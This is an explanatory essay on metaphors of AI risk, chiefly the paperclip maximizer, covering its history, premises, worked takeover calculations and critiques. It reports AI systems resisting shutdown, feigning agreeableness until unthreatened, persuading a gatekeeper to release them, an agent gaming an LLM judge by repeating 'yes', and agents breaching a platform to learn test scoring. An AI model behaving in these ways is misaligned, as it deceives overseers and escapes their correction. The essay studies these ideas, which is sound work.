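# Paperclips, Skynet, shoggoths and other images of AI risk

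## What are these images, and how does a metaphor carry an argument?

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence systems cause large-scale harm, up to human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Researchers debate it in papers about training methods and test results, but public argument relies largely on a few images, some frightening and some soothing.

The paperclip maximizer is an imagined superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task) that turns the world into paperclips because its only goal is to increase their number. Skynet, the military computer network in the Terminator films, becomes self-aware and attacks humanity. The shoggoth is a formless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. In a drawing that spread online, it represents a language model and holds up a small smiley-face mask. Some people compare building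 AI to summoning a demon that the summoner cannot command. The genie grants a wish exactly as worded and ruins the person who made it, and Frankenstein's monster turns on his creator. Other images are reassuring. People call AI a tool, which does nothing until somebody picks it up. They also compare it to electricity, which was dangerous at first and is now wired into homes everywhere, and to the printing press, which alarmed some people at the time but which few today would want to undo.

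### The argument behind the alarming images

Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions, so someone looking for a fault can search for the line that caused it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how today's leading AI systems learn from data instead. Each model is a network of simple processing units. When it makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units, and over billions or trillions of examples these adjustments produce abilities that nobody programmed. Developers then refine the model by rewarding the outputs they want and penalizing those they don't.

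This procedure selects for behavior that scores well, but a good score is only a stand-in for what the developers want. Suppose a company wants true answers and asks people to rate the ones its system gives. A system that has learned to sound convincing may score as well as one that has learned to be right. Researchers call the general problem misalignment. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines a misaligned system as one that pursues unintended objectives.

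When a misaligned chatbot gives bad answers, its developers retrain it. An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks by choosing and taking actions itself, so its errors can do damage before anyone reviews them. It may also have reason to avoid retraining, because whatever its goal, it will achieve less of it if someone switches it off or gives it a different one. This is part of a claim called instrumental convergence. A more capable system would be better at avoiding shutdown or retraining, and a superintelligence could out-plan the people trying to correct it.

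The evidence for this argument is uneven. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies for signs of eight properties that could help a system escape control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments. The two studies of autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself without help, gave conflicting evidence. No study scored high on external validity, so behavior in these artificial tests may not predict behavior in real use. The sample also leaned toward famous and striking results, which makes the modest verdict more notable.

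In other ways, the review may understate the risk. It covers systems available up to mid-2025, which the reviewers say are a generation behind the frontier. They also suspect that nobody can responsibly run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities. And they left out passive loss of control, a slower route that no famous monster represents, in which people hand decisions to AI under competitive pressure until meaningful oversight becomes impractical.

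Even this plain version of the argument contains metaphors. In *Metaphors in AI and genomics* (Making Science Public, 2026), the linguist Brigitte Nerlich points out that "learning", "attention", "memory" and "training" are metaphors so established in the technical vocabulary that people hardly notice them. Some critics would replace "the model learns" with "the algorithm performs calculations". The word that matters most for AI risk is "goal". Uuk and colleagues question whether the systems in the deception studies are pursuing goals when they deceive their testers, or matching patterns under artificial prompts. The scientific dispute is therefore partly about how literally to take the word "goal".

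### Source, target and mapping

The modern study of metaphor owes much to Lakoff and Johnson's *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), which holds that metaphor shapes thought and action as well as language. Their best-known example is argument as war. English speakers talk of attacking positions, defending claims, and winning or losing arguments, and they often argue in that spirit. War is the metaphor's source, the familiar thing it borrows from, and argument is its target, the thing it describes. The mapping is the set of features carried from source to target: the other person becomes an opponent, a claim becomes a position, and changing one's mind becomes a defeat. Nobody has to argue for that last feature, because it comes with the others. Lakoff and Johnson ask the reader to imagine a culture that treats argument as a dance, in which the participants aim for a balanced performance and nobody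 loses.

Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, breaks analogical reasoning into steps. People first line up the relations that two things share, as when they treat electric current as flowing water. If the source (water) has a further feature connected to those relations, they project it onto the target (current) as a "candidate inference". Such inferences may be wrong, so a careful reasoner checks them against what is already known about the target. An explicit argument from analogy has the same structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), it cites accepted similarities between two systems to support the conclusion, usually with less than certainty, that a further similarity exists. A metaphor can suggest that further similarity without anyone stating it as a conclusion, and people who don't notice the conclusion seldom check it.

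People are also poor at choosing what to draw analogies from. Gentner reports an experiment in which participants had to devise a persuasive analogy for a scenario that shared its underlying structure with a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70 percent used the film when the scenario also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30 percent when only the structure matched. A news story with a robot in it will tend to remind people of robot films, whether or not their plots fit.

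### The internet as a highway

An example from an older technology shows how a metaphor carries an argument, and we now know how that technology turned out. On December 21, 1993, US Vice President Al Gore explained the coming communications network to journalists in Washington. The White House transcript, *Remarks by the Vice President at the National Press Club Newsmaker Luncheon* (1993), compares the network to a highway system in unusual detail. The network would resemble the interstates of the 1950s, with main routes and feeder roads. Highways are made of concrete, macadam or gravel, and the new ones would be made of fiber-optic cable, coaxial cable or wireless links. A television program, which contains far more data than a telephone call, was a wide load that needed a wide road.

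Capacity, congestion and the value of connecting everyone are real properties of both road and information networks. Gore also drew on history. After the Second World War, he said, the country outgrew its two-lane roads and built the interstates, which contributed enormously to its economic dominance. Now it had outgrown the "two-lane information roads" built for telephones. Listeners could infer for themselves that building the new network would bring prosperity again. Gore had other evidence, including an information sector worth more than 12 percent of GDP, but the highway comparison made his forecast feel like something the country had already tried.

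Other features of highways do not carry over. Someone who sends a file still has it, unlike someone who ships goods by truck, and much of the later trouble over copyright and privacy comes from that difference. Gore himself noted that, unlike the interstates, these highways would be built and paid for mainly by the private sector.

Gore had to say so because the metaphor suggests the opposite. The interstates were a federal program, and Educom Review's *The Information Superhighway Metaphor and the Politics of Public Good* (1994) describes people who took the comparison itself as a justification for government involvement. Gore had earlier leaned that way too. Elon University's collection of early internet predictions records, under January 1993, the view that government should build the data superhighway and private industry should then operate it. The metaphor remained in use after that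 plan changed within the year.

Other critics drew opposing conclusions from the same highway metaphor. Monberg (1994), in *Welcome to the Emerald City! Please Ignore the Man Behind the Curtain*, observed that highways serve people who can afford cars, enrich giant companies and divide cities by income and race. Monberg proposed an "information sidewalk" instead, open to children and the poor, where neighbors meet. In January 1998 the writer Virginia Postrel objected that the highway image implied government funding, teams of experts and large bureaucracies, as Wyatt (2004) recounts in *Danger! Metaphors at Work in Economics, Geophysiology, and the Internet*.

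Who was right depended on facts about cables, costs and competition. The highway metaphor couldn't settle that, but it did influence which facts people thought to ask about. Cohen and Blavin (2002), in *Gore, Gibson, and Goldsmith*, make this point about judges and lawyers, whose metaphors for the internet highlighted some aspects of a problem and obscured others. According to EDUCAUSE's *What Should We Call the Net?*, for example, the highway metaphor assigned clear roles to government and business but left out education and research. Wyatt credits Gore's metaphor with guiding a range of policies and adds that it was significantly more successful than the policies themselves.

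### Thought experiments, metaphors, memes and stock pictures

The images of AI risk are not all metaphors, and a fair objection to one kind can miss another entirely.

In a thought experiment, we imagine an unreal case in order to isolate one premise. Physics teachers use frictionless surfaces this way, and a student who objects that no surface is frictionless has misunderstood the exercise. The paperclip maximizer, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2003, began as a thought experiment. Its silly goal isolates the premise that high intelligence does not guarantee sensible aims (the orthogonality thesis), so "Nobody would build that" is a weak objection. A critic would do better to dispute the premise, or to show that the setup assumes what it was supposed to establish. Thought experiments most commonly fail when people mistake the imagined case for a forecast.

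A metaphor makes a looser and wider claim, that one thing is like another in ways that matter. It goes wrong when a feature of one is wrongly matched to the other, as happened with the highway metaphor over who would pay.

Internet memes, such as the shoggoth drawing, are pictures or phrases that people copy, alter and pass on, usually without the explanation that came with the first version. Memes go wrong when their meaning drifts. The joke survives copying better than the claim does, so after enough rounds two people can post the same monster and mean different things by it. The shoggoth may then have no single meaning, though one can still ask what a particular version meant to the person who drew it.

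Stock pictures are the oddest case, because nobody asserts anything with them, so there is no claim for an author to defend or a critic to refute. An editor illustrating an article about mortgage software searches a picture library for "artificial intelligence" and chooses a robot with red eyes. The article may never mention robots, but everyone who scrolls past sees AI associated with one. Better Images of AI, a project led by Tania Duarte of the British non-profit We and AI, works on this problem.

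One image can belong to several kinds at once or move between them, and each move changes which criticisms of it are fair. Nerlich lists the paperclip maximizer among metaphors, and many people know it only as a joke.

### How large the stock has become

The famous images are a small part of the metaphors in circulation. At the end of 2025, Nerlich surveyed the research in Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI* and found dozens of new papers, most of them from that year. One team had gathered more than 12,000 metaphors from a representative sample of Americans over 12 months. A 2023 review by Matthijs Maas sorted 55 analogies by the aspect of AI they emphasize, such as what it is, how it works or how people use it. Students and teachers have compared AI to high-heeled shoes (elegant, but easy to fall over in), fast food, autotune and a "clueless intern".

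Nerlich ranks many of these images by how human they make AI seem. Maps and calculators are at the bottom, followed by libraries, gardens, parrots, interns and coaches, with the genie, the Terminator and the shoggoth at the top. Most of the reassuring images are near the bottom and most of the alarming ones near the top, so people who disagree about AI risk are often partly disagreeing about where AI belongs in this ranking. But the ranking conflates power with likeness to a person. The shoggoth, Lovecraft's monster, is frightening because it is nothing like a person, and the paperclip maximizer has superhuman abilities and a motive no human has ever had. Both are warnings against assuming that a powerful mind must resemble a human one.

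Metaphors for AI also change quickly. In Making Science Public's *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI*, Nerlich compares a list from August 2024, with many oracles, crystal balls and wizards, to one from 2025 full of funhouse mirrors, snake oil and "theft-tech". Nerlich reads this as a move from wonder to reckoning, and from vague dangers such as Pandora's box to specific harms. But the first list reflected public talk and the second came from academic papers, which tend to be more critical, so some of the change may come from the difference in sources.

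The 2025 survey listed the vocabulary of AI safety itself, including "guardrails" and "alignment", among the gaps it identified. It quotes the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe on a headline claim that AI could be on a dangerous path without guardrails. Stilgoe asked whether the sensible response to a dangerous path is a guardrail or a different path. The word "guardrail" implies that the path is the right one and that the only danger is leaving it. Nerlich has since begun to fill the gap with 2026 posts on Making Science Public about "control" and "pacing the frontier", a phrase from an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

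### Four questions for any image

It helps to ask the same four questions of each image. What claim about AI does a person make by using it? Which features of the source have a real counterpart in AI systems? Which do not, including any the image implies without stating? And what do audiences take from it? Close reading and technical knowledge help a great deal with the first three. The fourth needs evidence about audiences, because a speaker's intentions are a poor guide to what people take from an image. Gore, for example, told his audience that private companies would build the highway, but four years later Postrel was still attacking it as a federal project.

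## What was the paperclip maximizer meant to show?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom brought the paperclip maximizer into the debate to show that an AI could destroy humanity without malice and without any flaw in its reasoning. It would need only great ability and a goal that gives no weight to people. Neither writer expected anyone to build a paperclip maximizer. The argument doesn't depend on paperclips, and an older version used a problem in mathematics.

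### The machine that wanted a proof

Credit for the older version usually goes to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. In Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's retelling in their standard AI textbook, a program set to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, might take over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. The attribution is loose, and *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a wiki entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, traces the idea to Minsky only "possibly", and in slightly different words.

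Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examined the scenario in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). In his version, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. At the time he thought this fairly easy to avoid. If the AI cared about people and the proof was only one of its tasks, he argued, then an AI intelligent enough to rebuild the solar system would realize that doing so would kill them. Engineers would also see many small mistakes of the same kind in the laboratory first. The catastrophe required somebody to make the proof the AI's only ultimate goal, which he called "sheer gibbering stupidity". Skeptics now make much the same objection to the paperclip scenario.

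### Who thought of paperclips first?

The earliest known mention of a paperclip-making AI is in a message Yudkowsky sent on March 11, 2003 to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped technology would radically extend human abilities. He wrote that he would be less disturbed by hostile AIs if he expected them to have any quality beyond "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He did not explain the example or present it as new.

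The first full explanation came that summer in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), which uses paperclips twice. In a list of ways superintelligence differs from other technologies, Bostrom wrote that artificial minds need not have human motives, so one could have a "completely arbitrary" sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change it. Later, in a passage on what could go wrong, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the superintelligence starts turning first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

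Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) developed the example further. The AI starts out managing production in a factory, and Bostrom asks whether a more modest goal, such as making a fixed number of paperclips, would make it safe. He concludes that it might not, and the arithmetic below shows why.

The dates don't settle who had the idea first. Bostrom presented the paper at a conference that opened on July 28, 2003, more than four months after Yudkowsky's message, but he must have written it some time before the conference. Yudkowsky said on Sam Harris's podcast in February 2018 that, as far as he knew, the example was his. In 2023 he offered $200 for an even earlier message that he remembered sending, but searches of the old mailing lists have not found one. The older LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* credits Bostrom. On the Alignment Forum's *Paperclip Maximizer* page, editors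 changed the credit to conversations between the two men and then to Yudkowsky's mailing-list message.

Some people think Bostrom and Yudkowsky invented the paperclip maximizer independently, because they drew different lessons from it. Bostrom's programmers specify the wrong goal (outer misalignment), whereas Yudkowsky has since said he meant a goal that arises inside the system whatever its makers specified (inner misalignment). This is weak evidence, because Yudkowsky gave that account years later and it doesn't fit well with what he wrote at the time. In February 2004, he told SL4, a mailing list he had founded, that anyone who wants something besides paperclips "should not build a paperclip optimization process", which sounds like a warning about a goal somebody chose. The two men also knew each other's work, and Bostrom's paper cites Yudkowsky twice, though not for paperclips. They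 belonged to the same small circle and chose the same example within a few months of each other, so an unrecorded conversation seems likelier than coincidence.

### Why paperclips?

The example needs a dull goal. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a later version of the Alignment Forum entry by Multicore, Swimmer963 and Raemon, explains that nobody is likely to give an AI this goal and that, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, it carries little apparent danger or emotional weight. Readers would blame the war if the AI's goal were to win one, and they might weigh the cure against the harm if its goal were to cure cancer. Nobody would think a universe of paperclips might be worth the harm, so whatever goes wrong must come from how the agent pursues its goal.

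Paperclips have another advantage over the Riemann hypothesis as an example, because an AI can always make one more clip, using a little more metal and energy, whereas a proof is finished at some point.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument needs four premises:

1. **Orthogonality.** Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, including a worthless one.
2. **Instrumental convergence.** Agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation.
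3. **Great capability.** The agent can obtain those means even if people resist.
4. **No term for human welfare.** Nothing in the agent's goal counts harm to people as a loss.

If all four hold, the agent has a reason to take what people need to live, no reason to hold back, and the power to succeed.

Bostrom named this idea **orthogonality**. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like two axes of a graph along which things can vary separately. In *The superintelligent will*, Bostrom (2012) makes the claim "with some caveats", and it concerns which minds are possible, not which ones engineers will probably build.

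Yudkowsky's best argument that a capable agent could want paperclips for their own sake appears in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI* (2018), a podcast transcript. Suppose a visitor from another dimension offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip it makes. People would become very good at making paperclips. They would keep growing food and doing research, because hungry and ignorant people make fewer clips. Their planning would consist of answering factual questions about which actions lead to more clips. An agent that wanted clips for their own sake could ask the same questions and act on the same answers, because none of the planning depends on wanting the payment.

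The machine can know why people use paperclips without caring about that purpose. The usual objection is that anything so clever would see that its goal was pointless. In the 2004 exchange, Keith Henson, a member of SL4, suggested that the machine might reflect on what paperclips are for, move on to report covers, which hold papers better, and eventually abandon paper for magnetic media. Yudkowsky replied by asking why any of that would matter to a mind that wants only paperclips.

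It would also have no reason to adopt a better goal, because it would judge the change by its current goal, as Bostrom argued in a 2003 paper. But he limits this to minds with a definite, clearly identified top goal. Humans have competing drives and may have no top goal. Yudkowsky expressed a similar reservation when he told Harris that making humans smarter may well change what they value. The paperclip maximizer is therefore a special kind of agent, and the thesis requires only that one such agent be possible.

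The physicist David Deutsch resists the conclusion for a different reason. According to Harris, Deutsch thinks of future AIs as our descendants, whose values will grow out of ours. Yudkowsky answered that no definition of intelligence can guarantee this, because what a machine does once switched on is an empirical question. Harris then gave a fairer version of Deutsch's view, that a disaster is possible but people would almost certainly not be stupid enough to cause one. Orthogonality doesn't answer this version, because it is only about what is possible, not how likely it is. On Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan, who doubts Yudkowsky's wider case, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", which is all the argument requires of the premise.

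**Instrumental convergence** explains how a harmless goal leads to harmful behavior. Even a machine told only to fetch coffee has a reason to stop you from switching it off. Minsky's program is designed to find a proof and Bostrom's to make paperclips, yet both would try to take over Earth's resources, as the Wikipedia article *Instrumental convergence* points out. Yudkowsky described such "convergent subgoals" in 2001, before Bostrom named the thesis.

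He also listed exceptions, which remain the best objections. An AI whose goal is to shut itself down has no reason to survive, and neither does one that has achieved a goal nothing can undo. A convergent subgoal also has no "magical powers" over the goal it serves, so an AI that cares about people will not kill them to get hardware it would use to help them. The usual reply is that the thesis covers a wide range of goals, including most open-ended ones, but not all goals. The last exception challenges the premise about human welfare, on which much of the argument depends.

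**Great capability** is the premise that people most often attack with a joke. Harris reports that the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson would unplug an AI that made too many paperclips, or shoot it. Yudkowsky answered by asking what Tyson would do if he were the one in the box and someone less clever was pointing a gun at him. He would act agreeable and keep his demands to himself until the gun was no longer a threat.

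Yudkowsky once tested a version of this. A man on a mailing list insisted he would never let an AI out of its box, so Yudkowsky played the AI in an online chat and promised him $10 if he kept refusing for a couple of hours. The man later confirmed in a signed email that he had let the "AI" out. Bostrom's 2003 paper cites the experiment as preliminary evidence that a confined superintelligence could persuade people to release it. This evidence is very weak because Yudkowsky has not published the conversation, so nobody else can tell what persuaded the man or whether it would work on a trained guard.

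MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues more broadly that AI progress has no reason to stop at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Within a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. This is good evidence that AI can exceed human ability, but weaker evidence that it could take over the world. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself, whereas an AI trying to seize the world's steel mills would get one attempt, against opponents who don't follow fixed rules.

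The most common complaint about the paperclip maximizer is that nobody would give a powerful machine such a stupid goal, with no term for human welfare. Yudkowsky called the idea stupid himself in 2001, but the same text contains the beginnings of a reply. People want most things for the sake of something else. A manager wants paperclips because customers buy them to hold papers together, but doesn't want any of this badly enough to kill for it. If engineers turn the manager's request into the machine's ultimate goal, they remove the reasons behind it and the limits those reasons set. Yudkowsky noticed that people who worried about controlling AI were especially likely to suggest a single fixed goal, because it seemed to them to leave no loopholes.

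A superintelligence would probably be very good at working out what its makers really meant. Bostrom proposed using a similar ability in 2003, by asking the superintelligence to estimate what we would want if we had thought about it long and carefully. But it would act on the answer only if its goal already required this. A paperclip maximizer would treat the answer as information about people who might interfere. The thought experiment stipulates that the goal lacks any such requirement, so it can't show whether real training would leave it out.

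### An example with numbers

*Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky's entry on the Alignment Forum, describes an agent that, given two actions, always prefers the one it expects to lead to more paperclips. Suppose it can either buy steel and run factories, leaving people alone, or try to take everything people have. The numbers in this example are invented, and a plan that fails produces no clips.

| Plan | Clips if it works | Chance that it works | Expected clips |
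|---|---|---|---|
| Leave people alone | 1 trillion | 99% | 0.99 trillion |
| Take their resources | 1,000 trillion | 1% | 10 trillion |

A plan's expected number of clips is the number it would produce if it worked, multiplied by the chance that it works. Taking everything has an expected number about ten times that of the next best plan, even though it will almost certainly fail. The table leaves out the eight billion deaths because the agent's goal gives them no weight.

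The result depends on how capable the agent is. If the chance of a successful takeover fell below about 0.1 percent, the agent would do better to leave people alone, and it would look like a hard-working manufacturer. People who argue that an AI would rather trade with us than fight us are right about such an agent. But its goal would be the same, so it would behave well only while it was too weak to take over.

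Suppose the goal also accounts for human welfare by subtracting a fixed number of clips for each death, and that a successful takeover kills all eight billion people while a failed one kills nobody. At a 1 percent chance of success, an attempt causes 80 million deaths in expectation and gains about 9 trillion clips before the penalty. The agent will leave people alone only if the penalty exceeds roughly 113,000 clips per death. If a successful takeover yielded a thousand times as many clips, the penalty would have to be about 125 million. Any fixed penalty per death fails once there is enough to gain, so merely including human welfare in the goal is not enough to protect people.

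All this assumes an agent that compares plans explicitly, trusts its own estimates, and values the trillionth clip as much as the first. The conclusion depends heavily on the last assumption. If the agent valued clips by the square root of their number, so that each extra clip mattered less, it would value the peaceful plan about three times as much as the takeover. The takeover would become attractive again once its chance of success passed roughly 3 percent, so a more cautious agent is safer but still has the same reason to attack if it is powerful enough.

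### Would a limit of one million clips help?

The obvious fix is to give the agent a limited goal, such as making at least one million paperclips. It scores 1 if it has made that many and 0 otherwise, so extra clips earn nothing. The agent makes a million and counts them, but it is only 99.9 percent sure that it has finished, because its sensors may have failed or some of the clips may be defective.

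If the agent stops, its expected score is 0.999. If it took over more factories and computers, it could make spare clips and check its count until it was 99.999 percent sure it had made enough, which would raise its expected score to 0.99999. The gain is less than a thousandth of a point, but the goal contains nothing that would outweigh it. The agent values the factories and the people who were using them only as ways to raise that number.

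In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom is pessimistic about fixed targets because an agent that reasons well about evidence never becomes completely certain of a fact about the world, so it always has something left to check. This uncertainty also weakens one of Yudkowsky's exceptions from 2001. No later event can undo having made a million clips, so an agent that knew it had succeeded would have nothing left to do, but one that was only almost sure could still keep checking.

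The agent would try easy checks first, and a recount or a box of spares might bring it most of the way to certainty. After that, the risk of failure would not restrain it. If people fought back and destroyed both the agent and the clips, it would still have made them, so its expected score would be no lower than if it had stopped. The agent would have something to lose if its goal were instead for a million clips to exist on a certain date. If people might respond to a takeover by destroying the clips, leaving it with a score of 0, the takeover would be worthwhile only if the chance of that was below about 1 in 1,000. If a recount had already raised its confidence to 99.99 percent, the chance would have to be below about 1 in 11,000. A weak agent with this second goal would therefore stop, but a superintelligence that faced no serious opposition might not.

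The designers could also tell the agent to stop once it is 99 percent sure, and in this example it would stop. But Bostrom points out that such a rule only sets a minimum. When the agent is first choosing how to make the clips, a plan to seize the whole planet may also reach 99 percent, and the rule gives the agent no reason to prefer a modest plan. Alternatively, the designers could penalize the agent for the disruption it causes. A penalty of 0.01 for seizing other people's property would be ten times the gain from checking. But the designers would then have to define "seizing" and "other people's property" so that a much cleverer agent could not find a loophole, which would amount to writing the missing term for human welfare.

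## How is the paperclip maximizer misread, and does it still fit?

IFLScience's *How A Super-Intelligent AI Designed To Make Paperclips Could End Up Killing Us All* (September 12, 2026) is a typical press version of the thought experiment. Its subheading accurately says that an AI "doesn't have to be evil" to destroy us, because some might just want to make office equipment. But the picture shows an army of robots, and its caption mentions robot overlords, so readers who only glance at the page may think the danger comes from evil machines.

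The headline describes an AI "designed to make paperclips", but Yudkowsky now says that the scenario was meant to be one in which nobody chose that goal.

### The careless order

In the most familiar version, a business asks for paperclips and gets far too many. The commentator Richard Hanania tells this version in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, where a paperclip company makes the decisive breakthrough in AI and the machine's goal follows from who designed it. This is outer misalignment, in which the makers specify the wrong goal.

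Outer misalignment happens in real systems on a small scale. *Varieties of Doom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong by a writer known as JDP, describes an AI agent trained with a language model as its judge. The judge answered questions about the agent's work, and the agent earned a reward for a "yes", which was meant to indicate good work. At first the agent repeated the word "yes" only occasionally, but training reinforced the habit until the word filled its output. This led the judge to answer "yes" to any question, so the agent earned the reward whether or not its work was good.

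Hanania's version is close to Bostrom's, in which programmers design a goal badly and build it into the machine as its only goal. The popular retellings go wrong when they turn the goal into an order. Someone who types "make as many paperclips as you can" into a chatbot is instructing a system that training has already shaped in many other ways, and the chatbot may well ask how many are needed. People who imagine the maximizer as a chatbot tend to conclude that more careful wording would solve the problem.

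### From paperclips to squiggles

According to Yudkowsky's later account, an AI's makers could specify a perfectly good goal and still get a paperclip maximizer, because training can leave the system with a different goal from the one they specified. This failure is called inner misalignment.

Suppose the paperclip company is careful to reward its AI only when the factory makes a profit, obeys the law and hurts nobody. Whenever all of that goes well in training, the warehouse cameras also show rows of neatly bent wire. The AI might come to care about profit, law and safety, or it might come to care about neatly bent wire. Both versions would behave the same way in training and earn the same rewards, so the company couldn't tell them apart by watching them work. If the second version later became able to rearrange matter as it liked, it could make far more bent wire by keeping each piece microscopic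 and ignoring customers. The company described its goal correctly, so a better description would not have prevented this.

To suit this account, editors of the Alignment Forum entry renamed the paperclip maximizer the "squiggle maximizer", an AI that fills the universe with molecular squiggles shaped like paperclips. Nobody would order molecular squiggles, so the new name makes readers less likely to think the AI is carrying out a careless order. The editors also added a historical note, which at first stated as fact that inner misalignment was the "originally intended lesson". Someone later changed it to say only that Yudkowsky "has since stated" this.

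The more cautious wording is better supported. Yudkowsky's message of March 2003 fits either account, but his warnings of 2001 and 2004 concerned goals that somebody chose. The terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment" came into use only in 2019, through a paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. JDP goes further and writes of Yudkowsky's account, "I don't believe him." That seems too harsh, because people can have an idea years before anyone names it. Still, no known text from 2003 confirms the account.

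It is therefore unfair to call the careless order a misreading of the original. Bostrom's explanation, the first full one in print, describes a badly designed goal. The careless order is better described as the half of the problem that sounds easier to fix.

### A forecast about office supplies

Other readers take the paperclip maximizer as a prediction and ask how likely it is. JDP offers an unusually explicit estimate. The essay lists six traits that would make humanity's AI successors valuable in their own right, including consciousness, caring about others and a capacity for boredom, and gives each a probability of between 80 and 99 percent. JDP then multiplies the chances that each trait will be missing:

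0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0000004

That is 4 in 10 million, which JDP calls negligible while admitting that it seems a little extreme.

One commenter pointed out that the calculation treats the traits as independent. If a single flaw in training could remove several of them at once, the true figure would be much higher. Another objected that an AI could be self-aware, cooperative and eager to learn and still make nothing but paperclips. A third recalled Yudkowsky's view that a future missing any one of the essential traits would be worth almost nothing. On that view, JDP's own numbers give a 54 percent risk, the chance that at least one trait is missing, whereas the risk is negligible if a good future needs only one of the traits.

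No such figure could refute the thought experiment, which shows only that a worthless goal would be enough for disaster. The claim that disaster is likely needs separate support. MIRI, for example, now argues that superintelligent AI is "very likely to pursue the wrong goals". That claim is about what training produces, and the thought experiment is not evidence for it. Some popular accounts do explain that the argument isn't specific to paperclips. TDWI's *The Thought Experiment Behind AI Alignment* (2026), an explainer for people who work with business data, points out that a system with almost any other final goal would seek the same means as a paperclip maximizer.

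### Wouldn't a clever machine know better?

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), argues that intelligence includes working out what a speaker means in context, so an AI able to take over the world would not blunder by burying its owners in paperclips. On this reading, the paperclip maximizer is a stupid machine that the story wrongly calls intelligent.

Bostrom had already answered this in *Superintelligence*. He imagines an AI with the final goal of making people happy, which it achieves by putting electrodes in their brains. "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant," he writes, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. Human experts often understand an intention without adopting it. A good tax adviser, for example, uses knowledge of what the legislature intended to find a way around it.

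Frank Lantz's 2017 browser game *Universal Paperclips* puts the player in the machine's position. According to *Bostrom's Basilisk*, a review published by the digital art organization Rhizome, the player starts by clicking a button to make one paperclip at a time and spends the proceeds on automation. Later, a program learns to beat the stock market, "HypnoDrones" bring the world's population under control, and self-copying probes set off to convert the rest of the universe. The reviewer had to learn to care about clips instead of money. A friend who was playing late at night texted the reviewer that a cure for cancer was close, and that releasing some drones would probably finish everything. In the game, curing cancer helps the AI make more paperclips because it increases humans' trust in the AI.

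People who play the game know that a universe of paperclips is worthless, and they don't hate humanity. They keep playing because they have adopted the goal for the evening. Lantz gave them that goal, so the game isn't evidence about what goals real AI systems will have. But it does counter Pinker's argument, because players experience how someone can understand that a goal is pointless and still pursue it skillfully.

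### Do language models make the example obsolete?

JDP's essay offers a better version of Pinker's objection, arguing against Bostrom that AI systems will probably understand what we mean by the goals we give them before they become superintelligent. Several commenters were baffled because, in the passage JDP quotes, Bostrom grants that the AI may understand. One of them worked out that the disagreement is about timing. Bostrom's AI receives its goal early, when it is too simple to grasp what its programmers mean. By the time it understands, it is powerful and its goal gives it no reason to accept correction. Language models, however, could follow ordinary requests while they were still weak enough to retrain. Developers can use that understanding to set the goal, by rewarding a model for doing what people meant.

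This makes outer misalignment easier to avoid, because nobody has to write human values in code. It helps less with inner misalignment, since a model can understand a request and still pursue a different goal. JDP doesn't think the problem is solved either, and expects that a sufficiently good planner trained only to maximize its reward could tamper with the reward more easily than it could do the task.

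In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Peter Salib and a co-author give another reason to think the example is dated. They write that the classic arguments treated an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which are compatible with human survival. Language models learn by imitating human writing, so their goals should end up roughly human. They find it hard to imagine a current model counting and recounting its user's paperclips until it had consumed the world.

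They also question whether a paperclip maximizer would make itself more intelligent, as the usual story requires. Humans can't be sure that a more powerful AI will share their goals, and an AI that designed its own successor would have the same problem. A paperclip maximizer's successor might prefer staples. This is a good reason for such an AI to be careful, but it would still choose the option with the most expected paperclips. If a successor could make a thousand times as many, a 1 percent chance that it still wanted paperclips would justify the gamble.

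But the AI Frontiers essay also explains how the old picture could become relevant again. Developers of reasoning models add a second stage of training, which rewards correct answers to problems a computer can check, such as math problems. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned in a similar way and developed strategies that seem alien to people. Such training could pull a model away from the human goals it picked up through imitation. This warning has held up better than the reassurance about recounting paperclips, because in July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into another company's platform, apparently mainly to learn how a test was scored.

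The paperclip maximizer was never a good description of a chatbot. It is more useful for thinking about agents that developers train hard on a measurable result. But even these agents have a mixture of habits learned from imitation and reward, and nobody has shown that any of them has a single final goal.

### Is the story really about us?

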